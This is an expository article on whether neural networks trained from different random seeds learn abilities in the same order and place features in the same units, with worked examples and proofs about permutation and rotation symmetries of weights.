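# Reproducible learning order and random placement of features in neural networks

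## Two claims about what repeats between training runs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The weights start out random, so two networks of the same design end up with different weights even when they learn from the same data. They still usually become about equally good at the task, and they often learn its parts in the same order. The extent of this similarity matters to people who study the insides of trained networks. Someone who finds a component that detects repeated text in one network would like to know whether the next network has one too, and where to look for it.

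### Networks, runs and features

The input to a layered network is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output, consist of units. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies each input by a separate weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. ReLU, a common choice, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Each later layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, and the last layer produces the answer. In larger designs, "unit" also refers to the channels of an image network, which are small filters that slide across the picture, and to the attention heads of a transformer, the design behind today's language models. An attention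 head moves information from earlier positions in a text to later ones.

Neural networks are trained by gradient descent. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network is on the training examples, and the gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Each step subtracts a small multiple of the corresponding rate from each weight. In practice, a step uses only a small batch of examples, so the order of the data also affects the path the weights take.

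The starting weights have to be random. If all the units in a layer began with the same weights, they would compute the same output and receive the same update at every step. *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows this in a layer of 16 units, where the gradients of different units differ by 0.00 with constant starting weights and by up to 0.16 with random ones. A layer of 256 units with constant starting weights would be equivalent to a single unit. The differences between units therefore have to come from chance, and the network's design doesn't determine which unit will learn which feature.

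A run is one complete training of a model from one random start, and its seed is the number that fixes its random choices. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembles fifty such runs of language models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed controls the starting weights and how the training text is divided into batches. Each run has 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at the start, at each power of two up to step 512, and at every thousandth step up to 143,000.

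A feature is a property of the input that a network computes internally, such as "there is a vertical edge here" or "this word has occurred before". The assignment is the map from features to the units that compute them in a given run. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studies a small transformer with two layers of eight heads, with layers and heads numbered from zero. Heads 0:1 and 0:4 attend to the previous token (a word or piece of a word). Heads 1:6 and 1:7 are induction heads, which retrieve the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, so that the network can predict it again. This assignment comes from one seed. The study includes three more networks trained from other seeds, and so far there is no reason to expect their induction heads to be at 1:6 and 1:7.

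### The claims

The training runs compared here have the same design, training data and training procedure, and differ only in the seed s. Each ability studied has its own test and pass mark. T(A, s) is the first checkpoint at which run s passes the test for ability A, or infinity if it never does.

Claim 1 is that the functional learning order is the same across seeds. If T(A, s) < T(B, s) for one seed s, then T(A, s′) < T(B, s′) for every other seed s′. The claim is only about outputs, so one could test it by querying the checkpoints alone.

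Claim 2 is that the same units or weights carry each function in every run. If U(F, s) is the set of units, each named by layer and index, that carry feature F in run s, then U(F, s) = U(F, s′) for every pair of seeds s and s′. In the strongest form of the claim, the weights themselves also match. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, call the weaker form neuron identifiability. Testing the claim requires looking inside the networks and examining their units or weights.

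Both claims can hold to varying degrees, which researchers measure. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) similarly distinguishes developmental correspondence (a function forms at a similar point in training) from positional correspondence (it forms in a similar place). Trott finds that one simple kind of attention head appears at similar times across training runs, but not in similar places.

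Neither claim implies the other. The order could repeat while the units differ, and the reverse is also possible. For example, if a plain linear model's loss has a single lowest point, every run ends at the same weights, so claim 2 holds perfectly at the end of training. But runs that start close to the right values for different coefficients will get different parts of the task right first.

### The same network with its units swapped

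A network small enough to compute by hand shows why the gap between the claims is so wide. It has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output, with no biases:

- h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 2x₂)
- y = 3h₁ − 2h₂

For the input (2, 1), the first unit gives 3 and the second gives 0, so the output is 9. For (1, 1), both units give 1, and the output is 3 − 2 = 1.

If we swap the two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the first unit computes max(0, −x₁ + 2x₂) and has outgoing weight −2, while the second computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and has outgoing weight 3. For (2, 1), the units give 0 and 3, and the output is again 9. For (1, 1), both units give 1, and the output is −2 + 3 = 1. The two networks give the same output for every input because they add the same two terms in a different order.

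Their weights do not agree at all. Listed as incoming weights first and outgoing weights last, they are:

- original: (2, −1, −1, 2, 3, −2)
- swapped: (−1, 2, 2, −1, −2, 3)

The entries differ by 3, 3, 3, 3, 5 and 5. The squares of these differences sum to 86, so the distance between the two networks is √86, or about 9.27. The distance from the original to a network whose weights are all zero is √23, or about 4.80, so by this measure the original is much closer to a network that always outputs zero than to its own exact copy.

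Reordering the hidden units leaves the output unchanged at any width. Bürgin and colleagues write the two-layer network as W₂η(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are the matrices of incoming and outgoing weights and η is the activation function. If P is a matrix that reorders the units and Pᵀ restores their original order, then W₂Pᵀη(PW₁x) = W₂η(W₁x), because η acts on each unit separately and PᵀP is the identity. A layer of n units has n! orderings, which is 2 for the toy network and 3,628,800 for a layer of ten units.

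*Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) treats this permutation symmetry as the most basic equivalence between networks, since it holds for any activation function. Other equivalences depend on the activation. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's function unchanged, as does flipping the signs of a tanh unit's incoming and outgoing weights.

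All this concerns a copy made by hand. The next section gives a separate proof that ordinary training is equally likely to arrive at either version.

### A ladder of sameness

"The two runs learned the same thing" can mean at least six things, which the table lists from weakest to strongest. Each meaning applies at every stage of training, because runs that agree at the end may have learned differently before then.

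| What matches | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Order of abilities | Which individual questions each run gets right |
| Predictions at each stage | How each run computes them |
| Features, up to a rotation | Which directions line up with single units |
| Features in single units, up to reordering | The index of each unit |
| Unit indices | The size of the weights |
| Weights | Nothing |

A stronger match usually implies the weaker ones. Equal weights make everything else equal. Features at the same indices are also the same up to reordering, and a reordering is a special case of a rotation (if reflections count as rotations). However, matching features give matching predictions only if the later layers use them in the same way. Two networks with identical hidden layers but different output weights will make different predictions. Matching predictions guarantee the same learning order,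 because any test of an ability measures only outputs.

The training runs of van der Wal and colleagues pass through consistent learning phases across seeds, but they still disagree a good deal on particular questions. The measure of agreement here is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two networks always give the same answer and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. On multiple-choice questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled near 0.5 from about step 10,000 to the end of training.

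Equal predictions imply equal features in one case. *Irreducible Shallow Tanh Neural Networks Are a Manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) considers networks with one hidden tanh layer and no redundant units, meaning that no unit is constant, ignored by the output, or a copy of another up to sign. If two such networks compute exactly the same function on some region of inputs, they have the same units up to order and sign. But networks that compute nearly the same function need not have similar weights in general. The paper rules out the worst behaviour near a network without redundant units, but it does not show how close the weights must be for a given closeness of outputs. Experiments also do not meet the result's conditions, because they compare outputs on a finite list of inputs, often only the top answer, in networks that probably do have redundant units.

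For deeper networks, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) prove a looser result in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. They count two runs' internal representations f and f′ as the same if some transformation h from a chosen family brings them within a tolerance ε (‖f − h∘f′‖ ≤ ε). The family can be all invertible linear maps, only rigid ones (rotations, reflections and shifts), or only reorderings with sign flips. If training determines the network's final outputs, then an intermediate layer is the same up to a rigid map, with ε proportional to √(2L + L²), where 1 + L bounds how much the later layers locally stretch or shrink distances. This factor grows quickly at first, reaching 0.14 for a stretch of one per cent and 1.73 for a doubling of distances. The theorem also assumes that both runs have reached the minimum of the loss, so we can conclude little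 from it about checkpoints halfway through training.

Two networks can learn the same features up to a rotation without having matching units. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different random starts and got accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each first-layer unit in one network, they then looked for the most similar unit in another. The best pairs had correlations near 1, but the worst had correlations of about 0.3, and some features seemed to exist in only one network. Groups of units often spanned the same subspace in both networks, while the individual units pointed in different directions within it. Different features in the same pair of networks can therefore match at different levels of the ladder.

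Two networks can have matching units without matching indices, as the swapped network shows. Layers, unlike the indices within them, come in a fixed sequence and are not interchangeable. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) reports that, in networks that generate video, specialised heads recur in the first block of separate runs, but their indices within that block overlap no more than expected by chance. Matching indices do not imply matching weights either, because ReLU rescaling changes the weights while leaving each feature at its index.

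Claim 1 belongs at the bottom of the ladder and claim 2 at the top two levels, so evidence for claim 1 is very weak evidence for claim 2, even when it looks striking on a plot.

### Order and timing

Claim 1 covers only the order in which a network learns things, not their timing (the training step at which it learns each one). Suppose one run learns copying at step 1,000, capital cities at step 4,000 and arithmetic at step 20,000, while another learns them at steps 2,000, 9,000 and 60,000. Both runs learn them in the same order, although every step number differs.

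Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found this pattern across different designs of image classifier. Stronger designs first learned the same images as weaker ones, but they learned faster and went on to learn more. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, compared the order in which language models reached a fixed accuracy on 91 small tasks. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation (1 for identical orderings, around 0 for unrelated ones) averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, although the times at which models reached that accuracy varied. These models differ in size and often in training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the random seed. The tasks also range from copying a word to multistep reasoning, and across such a broad range the correlation can be high even if tasks learned at similar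 times often switch order.

We should expect two abilities to swap order between seeds when they arrive close together. If each ability's arrival shifts by a few hundred steps from seed to seed, the order will hold across a gap of several thousand steps but can change across a gap of fifty. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an extreme case in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They trained small transformers to compute 16 output bits, each of which depends on three of the 16 input bits. The networks learned the output bits abruptly and in different orders across seeds, so Claim 1 fails on this task. Every bit is a problem of the same kind and size, so presumably nothing in the task favors learning one before another. Hacohen and colleagues also built artificial image sets on which the common order disappears.

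Timing varies too, sometimes drastically. In experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, language models of the same size trained from different seeds first completed a repeated sequence correctly at different steps, and some of the smaller models never did. But timing can also repeat. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports tight confidence intervals across three seeds for the step at which induction heads emerge, in each of six combinations of batch size and text length. Three seeds is a small sample, and the two studies measure different things, so they do not really conflict.

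Claim 1 also depends on how "acquired" is defined. Liu and colleagues found agreement when the pass mark was a fixed accuracy. The agreement drops substantially when the pass mark is a fraction of each model's own best score, because a weak model can reach most of its best score while still being bad at the task. Anyone who asserts claim 1 therefore has to specify the pass mark as well as the abilities.

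## Why symmetry leaves the choice of unit to chance

A swap made by hand shows that two different sets of weights can compute the same function. It does not show that training would ever arrive at the second set, since gradient descent might for some reason prefer the first. It has no such preference, and the proof needs three premises:

1. Reordering the hidden units of a layer leaves the network's function unchanged.
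2. The update rule commutes with reordering. Reordering the weights and then taking a training step gives the same result as taking the step first and reordering afterwards.
3. The random starting weights have the same probability distribution after reordering as before.

At every later checkpoint, therefore, any set of weights is as likely as its reordered copy. Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher (2018) proved this for layered ReLU networks in *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs*. They call this property exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of a set of random quantities does not depend on their order.

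### Which units can trade places

The previous section proved the first premise for a network with one hidden layer. In a deeper network, each hidden layer l has its own reordering P_l, so the weight matrix W_l becomes P_l W_l P_{l−1}ᵀ and the bias b_l becomes P_l b_l. The factor P_{l−1}ᵀ undoes the reordering of the previous layer, so each unit still receives the right inputs. The network's inputs and outputs are not reordered, because each position has a fixed meaning, such as a particular pixel.

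The same holds for other kinds of unit, as long as everything that belongs to a unit moves with it. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) covers attention heads. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (Lau and Su, 2026) covers the experts of a mixture-of-experts layer, which are small networks that a router chooses among.

| Unit | What moves with it |
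|---|---|
| Hidden neuron | Its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights |
| Convolution channel | Its filter, and the part of each next-layer filter that reads it |
| Attention head | Its query, key and value matrices, and its block of the output matrix |
| Expert | All its internal weights, and its row in the router |

Many training procedures add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Reordering the units doesn't change that sum either, so the whole training loss stays the same.

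### One training step, computed twice

The second premise is easiest to see in the two-unit network from the previous section. Suppose the training example is the input (1, 1) with target 0, the loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.01. Both versions of the network output 1, so the error is 1. The gradient for a unit's outgoing weight is the error times the unit's activation. Both units are active, so the ReLU's derivative is 1 and the gradient for a unit's incoming weights is the error times the outgoing weight times the input.

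| | Original | Swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 before: incoming; outgoing | (2, −1); 3 | (−1, 2); −2 |
| Unit 1 gradient | (3, 3); 1 | (−2, −2); 1 |
| Unit 1 after | (1.97, −1.03); 2.99 | (−0.98, 2.02); −2.01 |
| Unit 2 before: incoming; outgoing | (−1, 2); −2 | (2, −1); 3 |
| Unit 2 gradient | (−2, −2); 1 | (3, 3); 1 |
| Unit 2 after | (−0.98, 2.02); −2.01 | (1.97, −1.03); 2.99 |
| Output for (1, 1) after the step | 0.7202 | 0.7202 |

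After the step the two networks are still swapped copies of each other, and the next step starts from the same situation.

The general proof for a two-layer network follows the same lines. Write z = W₁x, h = η(z) and y = W₂h, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output y. The gradients are

- G₂ = δhᵀ for the outgoing weights W₂
- G₁ = (W₂ᵀδ ⊙ η′(z))xᵀ for the incoming weights W₁

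where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The reordered network has weights PW₁ and W₂Pᵀ. Its hidden values are therefore Pz and Ph, while y and δ are the same as before. Putting these into the formulas gives δ(Ph)ᵀ = G₂Pᵀ for the outgoing weights and (PW₂ᵀδ ⊙ Pη′(z))xᵀ = PG₁ for the incoming ones. These are the old gradients, reordered in the same way as the weights. With step size α, the new incoming weights are PW₁ − αPG₁ = P(W₁ − αG₁), which is the ordinary updated matrix with its rows reordered, and the outgoing weights work the same way. By induction, the two networks remain reordered copies at every step. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, carry out this induction for networks of any depth.

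The second premise does not follow from the first, because the ReLU rescaling from the previous section satisfies only the first. If we double the incoming weights of unit 1 in the original network and halve its outgoing weight, they become (4, −2) and 1.5, and the output for (1, 1) is still 1. To preserve the rescaling during training, the gradients would have to scale the same way as the weights, but the gradient for the incoming weights halves and the gradient for the outgoing weight doubles. After one step, the rescaled network outputs about 0.825 and the original 0.720, so they no longer compute the same function.

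### From the starting weights to every checkpoint

The third premise holds if the program draws all the weights of a layer independently from one distribution, as standard methods do. The probability density of a full set of starting weights is then a product with one factor per weight. Reordering the hidden units of the two-layer network only rearranges entries within W₁ and within W₂. The product therefore has the same factors in a different order, and the density does not change.

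The conclusion now takes one line. Let w₀ be the complete list of starting weights and T the map that takes a start to its checkpoint at some step t, for a fixed order of the data. Let Pw be the reordered copy of w, let A be any set of possible weights, and let PA be the set of their reordered copies. Then, as Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026) show in *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*,

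Pr(T(w₀) ∈ PA) = Pr(P⁻¹T(w₀) ∈ A) = Pr(T(P⁻¹w₀) ∈ A) = Pr(T(w₀) ∈ A).

The first equality only undoes the reordering on both sides. The second holds because the update rule commutes with reordering, and the third uses the symmetric start. If the data order is random too, the equation holds for each possible order and therefore also on average, as long as the order doesn't depend on the starting weights.

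Laurent and colleagues trained networks with two hidden units on an easy classification task and plotted the two units' outgoing weights against each other for 10,000 checkpoints. The main cluster of solutions appears twice, mirrored across the diagonal, as we would expect if training produces each ordering of the units equally often.

Starting with all weights equal also satisfies the third premise, but the units then stay identical, so there is no assignment of features to units that could be random. Symmetry guarantees only that no index has an advantage. For the placement to vary from run to run, the units must also end up with different features.

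### Minibatches, momentum and Adam

Practical training differs from plain gradient descent in several ways, but most of them don't affect the proof. Reordering the units changes neither the full loss nor the loss on a small batch, so the proof still holds as long as both networks are trained on the same batches. Momentum replaces the gradient with a running average of past gradients. If that average starts at zero, reordering the units reorders it at every step exactly as it reorders the gradients.

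Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight. With g for the current gradient, its step is

- m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)g²
- w ← w − α m̂ / (√ŝ + ε)

where m̂ and ŝ are m and s with a correction for having started at zero, and α, β₁, β₂ and ε are constants. Squaring, dividing and taking roots all act on each weight separately, with the same constants for every weight. Reordering the gradients therefore reorders m, s and the final step in the same way. (The same feature makes Adam treat rotations differently from plain gradient descent. Among all rotations and reflections, it commutes only with reorderings and sign flips, as *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) proves.)

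Muon, a newer optimizer, also commutes with reordering, although it does not treat each weight separately. It factors a layer's update matrix D into UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ is diagonal, and uses UVᵀ as the step. If we reorder the rows of D by P and its columns by Q, the factors U and V become PU and QV, so the step becomes PUVᵀQᵀ. Lau and Su build a family of optimizers around this kind of symmetry.

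Piven and colleagues list what SGD and Adam need for the argument to hold exactly:

- The loss on each batch does not depend on the order of the units.
- The optimizer's running averages start at zero.
- Interchangeable weights share the same settings, such as the learning rate.
- The rule for when to stop does not refer to particular units.

A training script that gave the first half of a layer a higher learning rate would break the third condition, and features that need fast learning might then appear more often at low indices. Ordinary dropout, which switches off a new random set of units at every training step, treats all units alike, so the distribution of checkpoints stays symmetric. If the same units were off throughout training, only reorderings that preserve this pattern would be symmetries. Optimizers that are themselves trained neural networks may be an exception, and Laurent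 and colleagues think the result most likely fails for one of them, VeLO.

### How often two runs agree

Suppose a layer has m interchangeable units, and in every run each of k features sits in its own unit. The first feature can be in any of m units, the second in any of the remaining m − 1, and so on, so there are m!/(m − k)! possible assignments. Reordering the units can turn any assignment into any other, and reordered checkpoints are equally likely, so all assignments have the same probability. Two independent runs therefore have the same assignment with probability (m − k)!/m!, which is 1/m for a single feature.

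| Units (m) | Features (k) | Chance of agreeing on all features | Chance of agreeing on one given feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 2 | 1/56 | 1/8 |
| 8 | 8 | 1/40,320 | 1/8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 1/10³⁰ | 1/1,000 |

Partial agreement is much more common than full agreement. With four units and two features, the chance that at least one feature sits at the same index in both runs is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/12 = 5/12.

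When a feature occupies several units with the same role, only the set of units matters. The small transformer described earlier has two induction heads among the eight heads of its second layer. Eight heads form 28 pairs, so another run that also has two induction heads in that layer has a 1/28 chance of having them in the same two places. If both runs also have two previous-token heads in the first layer, the chance that both pairs match is 1/28 × 1/28 = 1/784, because the two layers are reordered independently.

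Coincidences are easy to find in small samples. If each of four runs has one induction head, placed at random among eight heads, the chance that at least two runs share an index is 1 − (8 × 7 × 6 × 5)/8⁴, or about 59%. With nine runs, at least two must match. A researcher therefore learns little from seeing the same index again, unless matches clearly outnumber those expected by chance.

The formula also assumes that the test for a feature depends only on what a unit does. A script that checks the heads in order and reports the first one above a threshold will favor low indices whenever several heads pass. Its results would make the placement look more reproducible than it is.

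### Why a learning curve gives no clue to the index

Reordering the start changes where the features end up, but not what the network computes at any step. This has a stronger consequence than the matching probabilities. Let F be the function's whole trajectory, meaning the network's output for every possible input at every step. Let a be the index of the unit that carries some feature at the end. For any set B of trajectories and any two indices i and j, choose a reordering that moves unit i to place j. It turns each start with a = i and F in B into an equally likely start with a = j and F in B. Therefore

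Pr(a = i and F ∈ B) = Pr(a = j and F ∈ B).

All m indices are equally likely, whatever we know about F, so the index is statistically independent of the trajectory. The same proof works for the assignment of several features at once.

Someone with an exact record of a network's outputs throughout training would still have only a 1/m chance of guessing the index of its induction head. Two runs with nearly identical learning curves are no more likely to have matching indices than two runs with very different curves. No other invariant statistic helps predict the index either, including the highest induction score of any head in the layer. A plot of that score can show when an induction head forms, but not which head it is.

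This independence applies only to the index within a layer. The outputs may well show which features a network has, and perhaps which layer they are in.

### The twin run

The proof also shows how to construct two runs that satisfy claim 1 perfectly and fail claim 2 completely. The second run, called the twin run, starts from the first run's starting weights, but with every hidden unit shifted to the next index in its layer and the last unit moved to the first. Each unit takes all its weights with it. The twin run then trains on the same batches in the same order.

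At every step, the twin's weights are the original's weights with the same shift applied. Its units also have the same activations as the original's, reordered by one permutation that stays fixed throughout training, as *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) points out. The two runs therefore have the same loss at every step, learn every ability at the same moment, and give the same answer to every question, including the ones they get wrong. They match on every rung of the ladder of sameness up to features in single units, but not on the next rung, unit indices, because no single-unit feature has the same index in both.

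If the twin branches off from a later checkpoint instead of the start, Adam's running averages need to be reordered in the same way as the weights. If training uses dropout, the pattern of switched-off units needs the same reordering. Rounding differences are harder to avoid, because a computer that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different last digit, and these differences can grow over a long run. The twins are therefore exact copies only in exact arithmetic, and on real hardware their loss curves may slowly drift apart. The rounding errors are presumably far too small and erratic to favor any particular index.

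### Determined by the start, random across starts

The choice of unit is arguably not random, because training is deterministic once the starting weights and the data order are fixed, apart from small irregularities in parallel hardware. These initial conditions determine which unit will carry which feature, so running the same seed twice gives the same assignment.

The starting weights determine which unit learns which feature, but those weights are random. The probabilities 1/12 and 1/m are frequencies across seeds. They are also the right probabilities for someone who knows the design, the data and the learning curve but has not looked at the starting weights.

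The starting weights might let us predict which unit will become an edge detector. For example, it may usually be the unit whose random weights are closest to an edge detector. But this rule depends on a unit's weights, not its index. In the twin run, the same favorable weights are at the next index, so the edge detector forms there. Even with a perfect theory of how the starting weights determine the assignment, we would not know where to look in a network with an unknown seed.

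### What does not follow

The twin run is an artificial case, because two independent seeds almost never produce initial weights that are reorderings of each other. Every unit in one network would need a matching unit in the other with exactly the same weights, which has probability zero when the weights come from a continuous distribution. The symmetry argument compares each run with reordered copies of itself, which usually no one has trained. It doesn't show how similar two ordinary runs are once we disregard the order of their units.

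The symmetry argument does not prove claim 1. It also applies to the transformers that learned 16 output bits in a different order for each seed, because their units are interchangeable too. Symmetry makes the learning order independent of the placement, but the order may be fixed or random.

The symmetry also does not prove that the features of two runs will match after a suitable reordering. The early comparison of image classifiers described above found some features in only one network of a pair, which is consistent with the symmetry. Chijiwa (2023), in *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks*, studied whether some reordering makes the weight changes of one run resemble those of another. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Chijiwa proves that at the start of training, with high probability, some reordering makes the two runs' average gradients as similar as one likes,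 if the layer is wide enough. This is because nearly every unit in a very wide layer has a close counterpart in the other network. In experiments with such networks, the similarity persisted during training and was greater in wider layers. In modern architectures, it was weak or broke down after a few hundred steps. Independent runs are therefore at best approximately the same up to reordering, and how closely they match has to be measured.

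The argument also does not determine which layer a feature will be in. Reorderings act only within a layer, and swapping two whole layers generally changes the function, because the second layer works on the output of the first. In the theorem of Tsuchida and colleagues, the weight matrices between two hidden layers are exchangeable in both rows and columns. The first matrix is exchangeable only in its rows, because its columns belong to particular inputs, and the last only in its columns, because its rows belong to particular outputs. A feature can therefore appear in the same layer in every run even though its index within that layer is random.

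The layers of many networks cannot be reordered independently. Transformers and most modern image networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that x becomes x + f(x). The entries are added by position, so if we reorder x, we have to reorder f(x) the same way. All the layers joined by a chain of skip connections must therefore share one reordering. Three separate layers of four units have 24³ = 13,824 joint reorderings, but if skip connections join them, only 24 remain.

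A single feature still has a 1/m chance of matching between runs, because the shared reordering can move any entry to any place. But suppose the skip connection carries a feature forward, so that in every run it occupies the same entry in two joined layers. Two runs that agree on its place in the first layer must then also agree in the second. The chance of agreeing in both is therefore 1/m instead of 1/m², and the two matches are not separate pieces of evidence. The reordering must be shared only for the entries that the skip connections add together. The attention heads and hidden neurons inside each block can still trade places within their own layer.

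## When features are spread across units: rotation symmetry

The matching probabilities in the previous section assume that each feature has its own unit. But a feature can also be a direction in a layer's activation space, that is, a weighted combination of several or all of the layer's units. Such a feature may have no unit index, in which case asking whether two runs put it in the same unit makes no sense.

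### A feature without an index

Take a network that computes y = 5x₁ + 10x₂ through two hidden units with no activation function. In network A, each unit copies one input:

- h₁ = x₁
- h₂ = x₂
- y = 5h₁ + 10h₂

Network B rotates the hidden layer and undoes the rotation in the outgoing weights:

- h₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂
- h₂ = −0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂
- y = 11h₁ + 2h₂

Multiplying out the last line gives 5x₁ + 10x₂ again. Unit 1 carries x₁ in network A, but in network B x₁ equals 0.6h₁ − 0.8h₂, so both units carry part of it, and reordering them doesn't change that.

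Any invertible matrix Q can replace this rotation. The output of a linear network depends only on the product W₂W₁, which stays the same when W₁ becomes QW₁ and W₂ becomes W₂Q⁻¹. There are infinitely many such matrices, but only finitely many ways to order a layer's units.

An activation function that acts on each unit separately removes most of this freedom. Suppose both networks apply ReLU to their hidden units. For the input (1, −1), network A has hidden values 1 and 0 and outputs 5. Network B's sums are −0.2 and −1.4, so ReLU turns both into zero, and the output is 0 whatever the outgoing weights are. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which matrices one can apply before an activation function and undo after it. Without an activation function, every invertible matrix qualifies. With ReLU, only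 reorderings combined with positive rescalings qualify, and with the sigmoid (a smooth step from 0 to 1), only reorderings do.

They also transformed one layer of a trained image classifier, froze the network up to that point and trained the remaining layers for another 50 passes through the data. The network lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that a network that had reached 92% accuracy also failed to recover from a rotation.

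The axes of a ReLU layer therefore differ from other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such axes a privileged basis, but points out that features often fail to line up with them. A feature can therefore spread over several units even though each unit has a well-defined index. Godfrey and colleagues found signs of this in 32 pairs of image classifiers when they connected the early layers of one run to the later layers of another. When the connecting layer could only reorder and rescale units, the combined network lost less than about 10% accuracy at most positions. A general linear layer did clearly better, so the two runs correspond partly through mixtures of units.

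### Where transformers leave the axes free

In several places, a transformer multiplies by two matrices in a row with no activation function between them. An attention head, for example, decides which tokens to attend to by computing XW_Q(XW_K)ᵀ, where X has one row per token and W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. Only the product W_QW_Kᵀ matters. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, list the changes that cancel out in each part of the network:

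| Part of the transformer | Change that cancels out | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key matrices of a head | Any invertible matrix M: W_Q → W_QM, W_K → W_KM⁻ᵀ | Position encoding must not interfere |
| Value and output matrices of a head | Any invertible matrix M: W_V → W_VM, W_O → M⁻¹W_O | None |
| Residual stream | One rotation and one scale, shared by all layers | Normalisation without separate gains |
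| Feed-forward neurons | Reordering, plus rescaling in gated layers | None |
| Whole heads in a layer | Reordering | None |

Each head can have its own matrix M, as *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) shows for rotations. It therefore still makes sense to ask which head copies the earlier token, but not which of that head's value coordinates holds the token. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that the outputs of an attention layer determine only the product W_VW_O, not the two matrices separately.

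The condition on position encoding matters in practice because many language models use rotary encoding, which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. M then has to commute with all these rotations, so if each pair turns at its own speed, M can only rotate and scale within each pair.

The residual stream is the running sum that the skip connections carry through a transformer. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back. All the layers joined by skip connections must share one rotation G, just as they must share one reordering. Each matrix that reads from the stream undoes G, and each matrix that writes to it applies G.

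Normalisation limits this symmetry to rotations, reflections and a common scaling. Before a layer reads the stream, RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation preserves but a general invertible matrix changes. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, which would treat the axes differently. Li and Shen move the gains into the next weight matrix, where they don't break the symmetry. LayerNorm, an older variant, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Removing that direction from everything the layers write to the stream makes LayerNorm exactly equivalent to RMSNorm.

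This rewriting applies to a finished network. During training, the gains are still separate, so the axes may not be quite equivalent to other directions, even with a symmetric optimizer.

### Gradient descent respects rotations and Adam does not

The proof in the previous section needed a training rule that commutes with reordering. Gradient descent also commutes with some other changes to a linear hidden layer. If we multiply the incoming weights W₁ by an invertible matrix Q and compensate in the outgoing weights, the function stays the same, but the gradient for the incoming weights changes from G₁ to Q⁻ᵀG₁. One step of gradient descent then gives QW₁ − αQ⁻ᵀG₁. This equals Q(W₁ − αG₁) for every possible gradient only if Q⁻ᵀ = Q, which means QᵀQ = I. Gradient descent therefore commutes with rotations and reflections, but not with other invertible matrices.

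The distribution of starting weights has to be symmetric under rotation too. If the weights are independent Gaussians with equal variance, their joint density depends only on the sum of their squares, which rotation doesn't change. Uniform starting weights lack this symmetry because they fill a cube, and rotating a cube generally doesn't map it onto itself.

With gradient descent and a Gaussian initialization, the previous proof works with Q in place of P. In a linear hidden layer, a feature's direction is then equally likely to point anywhere. In a layer of m units, the squared cosine of the angle between its directions in two independent runs averages 1/m, so with 1,000 units the cosine is typically about 0.03 in size. Two runs that learned the same feature would look almost unrelated if we compared them coordinate by coordinate.

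Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, use a related symmetry of the inputs. Rotating all the inputs doesn't change how well a fully connected network with Gaussian initialization learns the task. This symmetry limits which functions the network can learn efficiently. The rotations in this section act on hidden units and leave the task unchanged.

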